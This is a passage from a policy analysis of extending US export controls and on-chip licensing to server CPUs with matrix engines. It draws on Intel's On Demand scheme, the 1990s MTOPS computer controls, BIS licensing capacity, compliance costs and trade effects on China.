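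Measured speeds differ less than theoretical peaks. *DualPace* (2026) cites tests in which AMX was up to 4.5 times as fast as the vector units on one generation of Xeon and up to 9 times as fast on a later one. With only the vector units, those chips would keep about 22% and 11% of their AMX speed. A job limited by arithmetic would need about five to sixteen times as many CPUs to finish in the same time, before counting the delays from connecting more machines.

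Without AMX, the 128-core Xeon would also be well outside the export limits. If its vector units match Intel's 8-bit figure, its TPP at the base clock would fall from about 4,194 to:

128 × 256 × 2.0 billion × 8 ≈ 524 trillion, or a TPP of 524

If the aim were just to keep fast matrix arithmetic out of certain countries, Intel could sell a version of the CPU there with AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions) permanently disabled, which would need no licences, meters or renewals. Even at the maximum clock of 3.9 GHz, that version's total processing performance would be only about 1,020, below every compute level in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

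Disabling AMX would do little to stop someone running a small model for one user. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on Xeon servers with AMX on and off. With 16-bit numbers and very few requests at a time, AMX improved performance by only 1% to 4%, but the gain rose to hundreds of percent with large batches. Memory bandwidth limits speed when there are few requests. In a large batch, the CPU uses each weight for many requests before reading the next, so arithmetic speed matters much more.

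With 8-bit numbers, turning AMX off increased the delay by as much as 1,700%, but Chrapek and colleagues attribute this to the software, which had no vector version of the 8-bit code. Programmers could write one, so counting on an increase that large would be a mistake.

A matrix-engine licence would therefore mainly restrict training and services with many users, which use the most computing power. A regulator could also limit the vector units, but video encoders, scientific programs and some databases use them, so this would slow a lot of ordinary work.

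### Intel's paid features and its laptop lock

Intel has already sold CPUs with features that customers could unlock after purchase. Intel's plan to do this was public by September 2021, when Box (2021) proposed Linux support for what Intel then called Software Defined Silicon. Intel later renamed it On Demand and offered it on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon CPUs.

The steps in the Linux kernel documentation (2022) resemble those in Petrie's design. The customer writes a key certificate and then a signed activation file into permanent memory on the CPU. The CPU's hardware checks the file against the certificate and changes the CPU's configuration, and the feature becomes fully active after the server is powered off and on again. Intel (2022) describes a meter that counts how long the CPU has been powered up and how much the customer has used each feature, in units of one second by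 default. The meter's record includes the CPU's inventory number, and the hardware can sign a fingerprint of the record for someone else to check.

Intel sold one-time activation and pay-per-use plans through companies such as HPE and Lenovo. The features included circuits for compression, encryption and moving data, as well as extra security functions, but not AMX. Neither sales model required a feature to switch itself off when a licence expired, which is the capability a regulator would need most.

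On Demand didn't last. Intel archived the scheme's public code repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed most of the related documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 chips don't have it. Customers had complained about paying extra for circuits already in CPUs they owned. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* expresses doubt that the scheme was ever widely used. O'Gara and colleagues cited On Demand as a licensing system in commercial use, and RAND's analysts treated it as commercially viable. It is still good evidence that a CPU can check licences for separate features, but not that customers will accept them.

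Intel Anti-Theft Technology could disable a whole computer. Intel advertised it as a new feature of PCs with its 2010 Core vPro business processors. The owner's IT department could send a stolen laptop what Intel called a "poison pill". The laptop would then show only the owner's contact details until someone entered a reactivation code. It could also lock itself after repeated failed logins, signs of tampering or too long without contact with a central server. The owner chose how many days without contact to allow, according to Sony, and a hardware timer enforced the limit.

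That timer worked much like an expiring licence, since a thief couldn't avoid the lock by keeping the laptop offline. But the owner had signed up for the service and could unlock the machine. Under a licensing regime, the regulator would have that power and the owner would be under suspicion.

Intel discontinued the Anti-Theft service on 31 March 2015 and ended support on 31 December that year. A user called aalat1 later asked on Intel's forum for help with a locked Sony laptop that held important encrypted files. McAfee, the security company that had provided the service, no longer supported it, and Intel's technician suggested asking McAfee again. This is one person's account, but it illustrates a problem for any on-chip licence. A server CPU may still be in use after the office that issues its licences has closed, so the designers would have to decide in advance whether the chip would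 then be locked or unlocked.

### The dispute over kill switches

Critics use the term "kill switch" for any mechanism that lets an outsider stop a chip. Under offline licensing, a regulator can stop a chip by no longer issuing licences for it, and the chip halts when its current one runs out. Nobody sends a shutdown command, but the effect is much the same, and some supporters want offline licensing for that reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt large-scale AI development on chips they had already allowed companies to buy.

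Congress has moved away from on-chip licensing since the May 2025 text of the Chip Security Act. The June 2026 amendment explicitly does not require a kill switch, but it doesn't ban one, so a chip maker could still add one.

Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches. In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, Nvidia's chief security officer denied that its chips had back doors and argued that building them in would help hackers. US chip makers could also lose foreign sales because of such suspicions.

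Hackers who stole the regulator's private key could make their own licences and run smuggled chips indefinitely. To shut down other people's chips, they would have to block renewals or get malicious firmware signed. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. This makes licences harder to forge but renewals easier to block. If six of nine regulators must sign, a thief needs six keys, but any four regulators can stop every renewal by refusing. To prevent hackers from destroying chips remotely, the guarantee-processor design keeps the tamper response separate from anything that can receive a remote command.

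Even without an attack, a licensing system adds a new way for a working computer to fail. A regulator's server could go down over a holiday, or a faulty update could reject valid licences. To reduce this risk, Petrie proposes letting chips store several licences in advance. Three monthly licences could keep a chip running through a long outage, but the regulator would also need up to three months to stop it. That may be an acceptable compromise for accelerators. But a regulator seems unlikely to accept even a small chance of simultaneously shutting down the CPUs in a hospital or a power company, which is a strong argument for licensing only the matrix engine.

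Governments could also misuse the system. O'Gara and colleagues warn that central control over chips could lead to overreach and restrict legitimate business. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets another country disable their hardware. Supporters reply that a group of governments could share this power, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Control over a country's CPUs would give much more leverage than control over its accelerators, because its banks, hospitals and ministries run on CPUs.

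The objection about owners' rights is strongest for chips already sold. Petrie suggests that if governments can't compel owners to install licensing firmware, they could make installation a condition of keeping the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Owners might reasonably see this as changing the terms after the sale. Buyers of new chips would know about the licence beforehand and might get something in return. Petrie and O'Gara et al. both suggest that chips with reliable controls could go to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Most CPU buyers would gain nothing from this, because they can already buy the same chips without an export licence.

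## How the United States controlled ordinary computers in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export "high-performance computers" to much of the world, and by 1999 some desktop machines were fast enough to fall under this rule. A 1997 law also required officials to visit every such computer sold to about 50 countries. These controls are the closest anyone has come to testing restrictions on commodity processors, and they worked badly in ways that are fairly easy to measure.

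### Rating a computer and ranking its buyer

A computer counted as high-performance if its composite theoretical performance exceeded a set limit. This was the measure that BIS replaced in 2006, partly because multimedia instructions inflated it. Its unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The manufacturer first rated each arithmetic unit in a processor:

Rating of one unit = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bit length ÷ 96)

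The part in brackets gives longer numbers more weight. It equals 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit and 1/2 for 16-bit. The manufacturer then added up the units. If they all shared memory, it counted the fastest in full and the others at 75%.

Intel's Pentium III had two units that could each complete two 32-bit operations per cycle. At 550 million cycles per second (550 MHz), each unit rated 550 × 2 × 2/3 ≈ 733 MTOPS, and the whole chip rated 733 + 0.75 × 733 ≈ 1,283. A second chip in the same computer added 0.75 × (733 + 733) ≈ 1,100, for a total of 2,383.

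Those results match the figures that manufacturers gave to Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), published that November, lists ratings for several mass-market processors, some of them not yet on sale:

| Processor | Available | One chip | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III Xeon, 550 MHz | October 1999 | 1,283 | 2,383 | 4,584 | 8,983 |
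| PowerPC G4, 400 MHz | October 1999 | 2,469 | – | – | – |
| Pentium III Xeon, 750 MHz | mid-2000 | 1,750 | 3,250 | 6,250 | 12,251 |
| PowerPC G4, 750 MHz | mid-2000 | 4,630 | – | – | – |
| Pentium 4, 1,000 MHz | late 2000 | 2,667 | 5,000 | – | – |

Motorola's PowerPC G4, which Apple used in its desktop computers, scored much higher than the Pentium III at a lower clock speed because its vector unit worked on several 32-bit numbers at once.

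The limit for a licence depended on where the buyer was. From January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence.
- Tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones.
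- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

For sales of computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, the exporter decided whether the buyer was civilian. In 1997, several computers were shipped without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China.

### The 1998 act

Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce passed each notice to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The act also required Commerce to visit every such computer after delivery, whether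 or not it had needed a licence.

The Wisconsin Project campaigned for the law, and its *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* used Commerce Department export figures to predict only two notices a week. GAO's September 1999 audit, *Export Controls*, counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, or about 16 a week. More than half were for China.

The agencies allowed 828 of the sales and objected to 101, mostly because they suspected a link to the military or to weapons programmes. Of the 101 resulting licence applications, Commerce approved 16 with extra conditions, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had received high-performance computers without a licence before the act. Some exporters got round an objection by cancelling the application and sending a computer rated below 2,000 MTOPS.

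The notices seem to have been a small burden on exporters. In a 2001 rule, *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, the Bureau of Export Administration (which later became BIS) estimated that each notice took about 15 minutes of paperwork. According to its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), the bureau returned 113 notices without a decision after they drew objections. Those notices were worth $16.8 million in total, or about $150,000 each.

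Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, told a House hearing that the process had "performed brilliantly" and did not burden industry. His main example in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999) is a computer that Digital Equipment wanted to sell to the Nuclear Power Corporation of India. The Indian company ran reactors whose plutonium India could have used in bombs, and the government refused the sale.

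### Visiting every machine

Commerce usually sent teams of two agents, who spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries, or asked US embassy staff to make the visit. The visitors read the computer's serial number, checked for upgrades and asked who could use it remotely. They also looked for signs of a military owner, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial office.

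| | First year (to November 1998) | Second year (to November 1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers exported to tier 3 | 390 | nearly 700 |
| Visits | 104 | over 240 |
| Computers exported to China | 191 | 473 |
| Visits in China | 1 | 46 |

China accounts for most of the gap in the first year. It refused all visits until June 1998, citing sovereignty. It then agreed to visits with conditions, but 82 later shipments lacked the Chinese certificate that the agreement required. In Russia, the Commerce Department visited 21 of 33 computers.

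Commerce reported that all 104 visits in the first year were favourable, meaning that the visitors saw the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. Another check, which was unfinished when GAO wrote its report, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Most of the second year's visits were to banks, telephone companies, insurers and railways, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999). Many of these buyers were visited several times because the law required a visit for each computer.

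Commerce's reports on the visits did not say how much they cost. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Report* (1999), William Reinsch, the official in charge, called them a "wasteful government expense" that did nothing for national security. Commerce also told GAO that the visits took agents away from investigations, but it couldn't name any other check it had missed as a result. The agency had 162 enforcement staff in fiscal year 2000 and made 684 visits that year for exports of all kinds. The bureau reported that 45 of those visits, about one in 15, led to further action.

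A visit showed where a computer was but gave only limited evidence of how its owner used it. Visits to check on other civilian goods with military uses had similar limits. Inspectors often didn't know what conditions the buyer was supposed to meet, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of a later GAO report on such goods.

### How the market overtook the limits

By December 1999, several desktop workstations costing less than $5,000 exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so officials would have had to visit each one sold to a tier 3 country. The government kept raising the limits instead.

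| Announced | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Eight Pentium III Xeons, 1999: 8,983 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight faster Pentium III Xeons, due mid-2000: 12,251 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | One PowerPC G4, due mid-2000: 4,630 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor server, due early 2001: 26,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clusters already built by 1999: about 70,000 |
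| January 2002 | 190,000 | Forecast 32-processor Itanium servers |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years. Officials asked what the industry was about to mass-produce, then set the July 1999 and August 2000 limits just above the servers that manufacturers expected to sell within months. By 2004, most new desktops rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*), so many would have exceeded the 1996 civilian limit.

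Clusters, which are groups of separate computers that work on one task over a network, caused a more basic problem for the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS.

A buyer in a tier 3 country could try to match a 28,000-MTOPS computer by linking Pentium III PCs rated at 1,710 MTOPS each. By rating alone, 17 would be enough. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clusters reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers, so a cautious buyer might order 50. No single PC would be fast enough to need a licence, a notice or a visit. Livermore estimated that linking the PCs would add 10% to 30% to the cost. The House Select Committee that investigated US technology transfers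 to China priced a parallel system at $40,000, compared with $1 million for a comparable vector supercomputer.

Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software its operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Clusters were also unsuited to problems that don't divide into parts that separate machines can work on at once, and to some military systems that need answers quickly. But the skilled labour to run them was cheap in China and India, and a research centre in India already had one. Another Indian facility, which was on the US list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes, was advertising a cluster of its own design.

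### Could the government have held the line?

The computer industry argued that the United States could not control ordinary computers, and that trying to would only shift sales to foreign competitors. Two Stanford studies for the Defense and Commerce Departments gave some support to the technical part of this argument. The first, in 1995, concluded that advances in clustering would inevitably weaken the controls. The second, in 1998, listed factors that make a computer hard to control, including small size, low price, large numbers in use, many sellers and little need for the vendor's help. The list also included whether users could add processors later and whether countries outside the controls sold similar machines.

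GAO repeatedly criticised the government for raising the limits without showing how this would affect national security. The 1998 act required the President to justify each increase to Congress by addressing foreign availability, all potential military uses and their effect on US security. The August 2000 justification mentioned only 22 of the 172 military applications that the second Stanford study had found running on computers up to the new limit, and it didn't assess the effect of any of them. The security concern had some basis, since the House Select Committee judged in *High Performance Computers* (1999) that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work.

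GAO also doubted that the larger servers were uncontrollable, a term the government never defined. The Defense Department said manufacturers would produce millions of four- and eight-processor servers. But an industry forecast the department had used was for about 550,000 four-processor and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor servers in 2000. Customers who wanted to add processors to an eight-processor server had to go back to the vendor. Germany and Japan, which the President had cited as alternative suppliers, had their own export controls.

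The government had based the last big increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available. When GAO surveyed ten companies, only Unisys had such a server, according to IT World Canada.

GAO was persuasive about eight-processor servers, which few companies made and which customers couldn't easily upgrade on their own. It never showed how the government could have controlled PCs, and its finding about clusters is probably the best evidence that the government couldn't. If 50 unlicensed PCs can match a licensed computer, a lower limit mostly inconveniences buyers who would rather have one machine. The notices were more useful because they drew attention to suspicious buyers, and the law worked better for screening customers than for limiting computing power. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law.

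### The measure that replaced MTOPS

By 2000, almost everyone agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure. It depended heavily on clock speed and ignored how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory. Commerce's technical advisers considered counting processors instead, but there was no agreement on what counted as a processor. They also considered using a standard benchmark program, but its results would have varied with the operating system.

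In April 2006 the United States switched to adjusted peak performance (APP), which Japan and the United States had proposed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains the calculation:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit floating-point operations per second, in trillions)

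The weight is 0.9 for vector processors like those Cray built and 0.3 for all others. Arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits is not counted. The result is in weighted teraflops, and the new limit was 0.75. The change let ordinary servers become much faster before they needed a licence, while specialised supercomputers remained controlled.

APP didn't solve the clustering problem. In the guide, a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 AMD processors and Cray's own network rates 6.39. A cluster of 1,024 four-processor servers, with processors of the same speed but linked by ordinary Ethernet, rates 0.00624, the same as one server. Commerce had also rated clusters this way under MTOPS. The exemption was realistic, since nobody could stop buyers from networking their servers, but it meant the rules no longer measured the total computing power a buyer could assemble. In June 2006 GAO, by then renamed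 the Government Accountability Office, found that the President's justification for the new limit still didn't fully meet the requirements of the 1998 act.

### What carries over to CPUs with matrix engines

The limits would still need constant revision. Under the old MTOPS formula, the matrix engines in Intel's 128-core Xeon would rate about 100 million MTOPS on 16-bit numbers at the base clock, some 500 times the last limit. They would add nothing to the chip's rating under APP because they don't do 64-bit arithmetic, but a limit aimed at AI would have to count operations on shorter numbers.

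The 1998 act also shows that writing a number into law is risky because the number becomes slow to change. The President could change the 2,000-MTOPS level for notices, but the change took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make Commerce wait much longer before revising its technical limits.

Clustering matters less for frontier AI training than it did for 1990s weapons simulations because the clusters must be much larger. Fifty PCs could match a controlled computer in 2000, and a university department could buy them without attracting attention. To match a cluster of 20,000 H100s on theoretical peak speed alone, a developer would need about 75,000 of the 128-core Xeons. A single order of that size would be hard to hide from Intel or the electricity supplier, although buyers could split it up.

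Commerce's agents also had no practical way to check a computer without travelling to it. GAO's 2000 report listed "tagging and remote monitoring" among twelve ideas for improving or replacing the controls, but officials objected that an unsupervised owner could tamper with the tag. They also expected foreign customers to object on privacy grounds. Attestation over a network now partly solves the tampering problem, and a regulator could use it to check thousands of CPUs in the time agents once needed to fly to a single site.

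An owner can block the regulator's messages, though, just as China refused to admit inspectors. Officials also warned in 2000 that remote monitoring couldn't show which applications a computer was running, and attestation doesn't solve that problem.

There would also be far more hardware to check today than in the 1990s, when Commerce struggled to visit 700 computers. If Intel sells 6 to 17 million Xeons with AMX a year, and just 1% of them go to countries of concern, that would be 60,000 to 170,000 chips a year.

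## What it would cost to extend controls to CPUs

Requiring licenses and location checks for server CPUs would give BIS more applications to review and owners more compliance work. Intel and AMD would lose sales in China, and buyers elsewhere might come to trust US chips less. Published figures give a starting point for estimating the administrative and compliance costs. Lost sales and lost trust would probably cost more, but how much depends mostly on how foreign buyers and the Chinese government would react.

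### Licences and inspections

Intel earned 70% of its 2025 revenue outside the United States and 24% in China, according to Medici List's summary of the company's annual filing. If server CPU sales across the industry follow the same pattern, foreign buyers account for 14 to 21 million of the 20 to 30 million sold each year. Buyers in China would account for 1.4 to 4.1 million of Intel's Xeons with AMX. These ranges are rough because Intel's revenue includes PC chips, and a CPU sold to a Taiwanese company may go into a server for a customer in Texas.

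The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications for goods of all kinds in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. GAO found that the unit that reviews them had 218 funded positions in 2024, one more than in 2013, although annual applications grew by 53% between 2013 and 2023. The 2025 total is equivalent to about 140 applications for each position funded in 2024.

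One licence can cover a whole order, so the workload depends on how many CPUs people buy at a time:

Share BIS could process = applications it can handle × CPUs per licence ÷ CPUs sold

The table uses the midpoints of the two ranges and assumes that BIS could spare capacity for 3,050 CPU applications, a tenth of its 2025 total.

| CPUs per licence | All server CPUs sold abroad (17.5 million) | Xeons with AMX sold to China (2.8 million) |
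|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 200 | 3% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 35% | all |

Even if BIS dropped all its other licensing work, it could license only about 35% of foreign CPU sales, assuming 200 CPUs per licence. Licences that cover several years of purchases would help, but each small buyer would still need its own.

Licensing the Chinese sales in lots of 200 would take about 14,000 applications a year, which would require 100 more staff. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), asked Congress for $11.7 million to add 38 engineers and technical experts. At about $308,000 each, 100 more staff would cost $31 million a year. Licensing all foreign sales in lots of 200 would require 625 more staff and cost about $190 million. BIS's whole budget request for 2027 was $450 million, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

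Buyers would also have to wait for licences. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an export licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. In a July letter for the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed BIS's current leadership for the slowdown and noted that Commerce had lost about 20% of its staff. But BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so most of the slowdown seems to have happened before 2025. The average also covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. Companies surveyed by the US-China Business Council (2026) reported applications that had been pending for one to two years. Even licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in early 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A company planning a new data centre might be able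 to wait that long, but a hospital that needs to replace a broken server couldn't.

Inspections are harder to expand than paperwork. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and its officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. At that rate, visiting 25,000 CPU sites, the number that a location check with a 1% error rate might wrongly flag, would take over 13 years. Kessler wants to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. At the 2025 pace per officer, the visits would still take five to six years. Enforcement officers were already handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

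### The cost per chip

The technical side of location checks is cheap for accelerators. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the think tank CSIS, estimates that a firmware update would cost under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the high end, the update and five years of servers would cost $63.5 million, or $6.35 for each of 10 million accelerators.

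Controls might cost about the same per chip for CPUs as for accelerators, even if a fleet five times as large needed five times as many servers. But someone at each site also has to keep the registry up to date and deal with failed checks. The next table assumes that this takes one hour a month at $75 an hour, or $4,500 over five years, regardless of the site's size. The accelerator price is the average implied by Deloitte's figures, and the CPU prices are round numbers.

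| | Accelerator | Top server CPU | Cheaper server CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Chips at the site | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Firmware and landmarks, five years | $6.35 | $6.35 | $6.35 |
| Staff time, five years | $4.50 | $225 | $225 |
| Total as a share of price | 0.06% | 2.3% | 23% |

The size of the site explains most of the difference in compliance cost per chip. A cloud company with 10,000 cheap CPUs in one building would spend 45 cents per chip on staff time, while a dentist's office with one server would spend more on compliance than on the CPU.

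CSIS also lists audits, incident response plans, and coordination between engineers, lawyers and sales teams. These are largely fixed costs for each company, so they too would burden small companies most. In Tech Policy Press, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer objects that responsible firms would bear the burden of tracking while smugglers found ways round it. The objection is stronger for CPUs, because a much smaller share of their owners have a reason to evade tracking.

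### Sales in China

China accounted for 24% of Intel's revenue in 2025, or about $12.7 billion. Much of that came from PC chips. Intel's data-centre division had revenue of $16.9 billion worldwide, so if China's share was the same there, about $4.1 billion came from Chinese customers.

AMD's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $7.75 billion out of $34.6 billion, according to *Segment Reporting*, a table in its annual filing. Applying that 22% share to its data-centre revenue of $16.6 billion gives about $3.7 billion. That figure includes accelerators as well as CPUs, and AMD sold about $390 million of one accelerator model to China in the last quarter of 2025. If these shares are right, the two companies had at most about $8 billion a year of Chinese server CPU sales at risk. AMD records sales by the customer's billing address, so some of those chips may have gone into machines that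 Chinese factories exported.

The amount at risk is growing. Intel's data-centre revenue was $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 78% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). A full year at that pace would bring in $29 billion, and 24% of that would be $7 billion.

Intel might lose much less than that at first, because it can't make enough Xeons to meet demand. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called additional supply the company's "immediate priority" (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). While the shortage lasts, if BIS blocks the sale of a CPU to a Chinese buyer, Intel can sell it to someone else. The loss would appear once supply catches up. By then, some Chinese customers would have moved their software to other processors.

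A rule that targets matrix engines would also affect Intel more than AMD, whose server CPUs have mostly relied on vector instructions. Intel has little accelerator business to offset any lost CPU sales. It admits in its annual filing that it has so far failed to become a significant seller of GPUs for AI, and it reports $1.3 billion in charges over two years for unsold Gaudi accelerators.

### What buyers could use instead

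Chinese buyers have several domestic CPU options, some harder to adopt than others. Hygon's CPUs are based on a design AMD licensed to it in 2016, and they run most Xeon software unchanged. Huawei's Kunpeng and Phytium's server chips use Arm's instruction set, so owners need Arm versions of their programs, which are now common. Loongson has its own instruction set, so buyers must recompile or translate their software. Alibaba's T-Head designs cores for RISC-V, which is still new to servers.

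Buyers outside China could also turn to Arm. Intel tells investors that Arm-based products are gaining ground and that large cloud companies increasingly design their own chips. It also expects that China's support for its domestic chip industry could increase competition.

Substitutes make a control weaker and more expensive at the same time. Suppose buyers replace a share s of the refused CPUs, one for one, with chips that run at a fraction q of the speed. Then:

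Share of computing power denied = 1 − s × q

If buyers replace 80% of the chips they can no longer buy with ones half as fast, the control denies them 60% of the computing power. If the replacements improve to 90% of the original chips' speed, it denies only 28%. Intel loses the same sales in both cases, so the cost of each unit of computing power denied more than doubles. Buyers can also make up for slower chips by ordering more of them, which takes only more money, space and electricity.

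Accelerators are harder to replace than CPUs. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that analysts generally judge Nvidia's H200 to be ahead of Huawei's accelerators in software, networking and performance per watt. A somewhat slower CPU is usually good enough for a web server or a database.

Even with good substitutes available, CPU controls could hurt China's AI industry by reducing its output of accelerators. China has limited capacity to make advanced chips, and its best factories, which also make accelerators for Huawei, might make fewer of them if they had to replace millions of Xeons. But they could make many ordinary server CPUs on older production lines, so it is hard to know how large this effect would be.

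### Trust and retaliation

Chinese officials and industry groups have accused Intel and Nvidia of selling insecure chips. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a review of Intel's products. It cited repeated security flaws and described Intel's Management Engine, a small built-in processor for remote administration, as a back door. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025 and, according to CSIS, cited claims by US experts that the chip could reveal its location or be disabled remotely.

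Beijing was already replacing foreign CPUs by then. Procurement guidelines from late 2023 steered government offices away from PCs and servers with Intel and AMD processors and towards an approved list of domestic processors. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has made some approvals for importing foreign AI chips conditional on buying domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio. They argue that each additional layer of monitoring gives China more reason to rely on its own computing and shortens the time in which US firms have any influence there.

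All of this happened without a US rule to track CPUs, so such a rule would speed up a replacement that is already under way. It would also give Beijing better evidence for its accusations. China could retaliate against products the rule didn't cover, as it did in 2023 when it barred critical infrastructure operators from buying from the US memory maker Micron. Intel and AMD's combined revenue from China, including PC chips, was about $20 billion in 2025.

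Sales in other countries may matter more. Outside the United States and China, Intel had sales of about $24 billion in 2025 and AMD about $16 billion. If distrust cost them 1% of those sales, they would lose $400 million a year. A 10% loss would be $4 billion, about as much as Intel's estimated data-centre revenue from China. Nobody has a good estimate of the percentage they would lose. CSIS compares the problem to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of worries that the US could control it through its software.

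The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that tracking could endanger all users, including the US and allied governments, which buy the same chips. An attacker who found a flaw in the tracking system might learn where military computers are, or disable them. The Center cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used it. However, that flaw let users evade the government's access and did not expose their messages, so it is better evidence that such systems fail than that they endanger users.

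The danger also depends on how the control is designed. The Center's warning about disabled chips concerns kill switches, which the June 2026 amendment does not require. But even a simple location check needs a program that answers outside messages, and many owners of sensitive servers try to avoid running one. A flaw in that program would endanger far more essential services on CPUs than on accelerators.

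### The dispute over tracking accelerators

The chip industry opposes mandatory tracking even for accelerators. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), calls the required features complex, costly and unproven in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), and warns that they could undermine global trust in US chips. Transformer reported that the SIA and other trade groups asked in July 2025 for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation.

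Supporters of the bill reply that most of the technology already exists. The CAIS Action Fund points out that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and that Nvidia's chips already report their temperature and power use. The group also considers the industry's demand for global validation circular, since nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it.

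Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters before its introduction that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's products. In November 2026, Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Later that month, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers, which makes his recollection easier to believe. Foster now plans a stricter bill under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

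Supporters have a weaker answer on trust. Six companies that track shipments told Congress that verification would increase chip sales by reassuring customers and speeding up export approvals, NBC News reported. These companies could profit from a tracking requirement, so their forecast deserves some caution. It is plausible for accelerators, because a buyer in Malaysia might accept location checks in return for a quicker licence. Most CPU buyers don't need a licence now, so they would get nothing in return for accepting tracking.

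### Only the fastest CPUs, and only large orders

A narrower rule might cover only orders of 1,000 or more CPUs that each have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6. An order of 1,000 of Intel's 128-core Xeons would match the theoretical peak speed of about 270 H100s.

Suppose that 5% of the Xeons with AMX that Intel sells each year are this fast, or about 575,000 at the midpoint of the estimated range. At $10,000 each, they would bring in about a third of Intel's 2025 data-centre revenue, so the real share is probably not much higher. If 24% of them go to China, and half of those are in large orders averaging 2,000 chips, then:

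Licences per year = 575,000 × 0.24 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 35

That is about a quarter of what one BIS licensing employee handles in a year. Compliance also becomes cheap. At a site with 2,000 of these CPUs, five years of location checks would cost about $8.60 per chip, or 0.09% of its price. If BIS refused every licence, Intel would lose up to $690 million a year, about a sixth of its estimated data-centre revenue from China.

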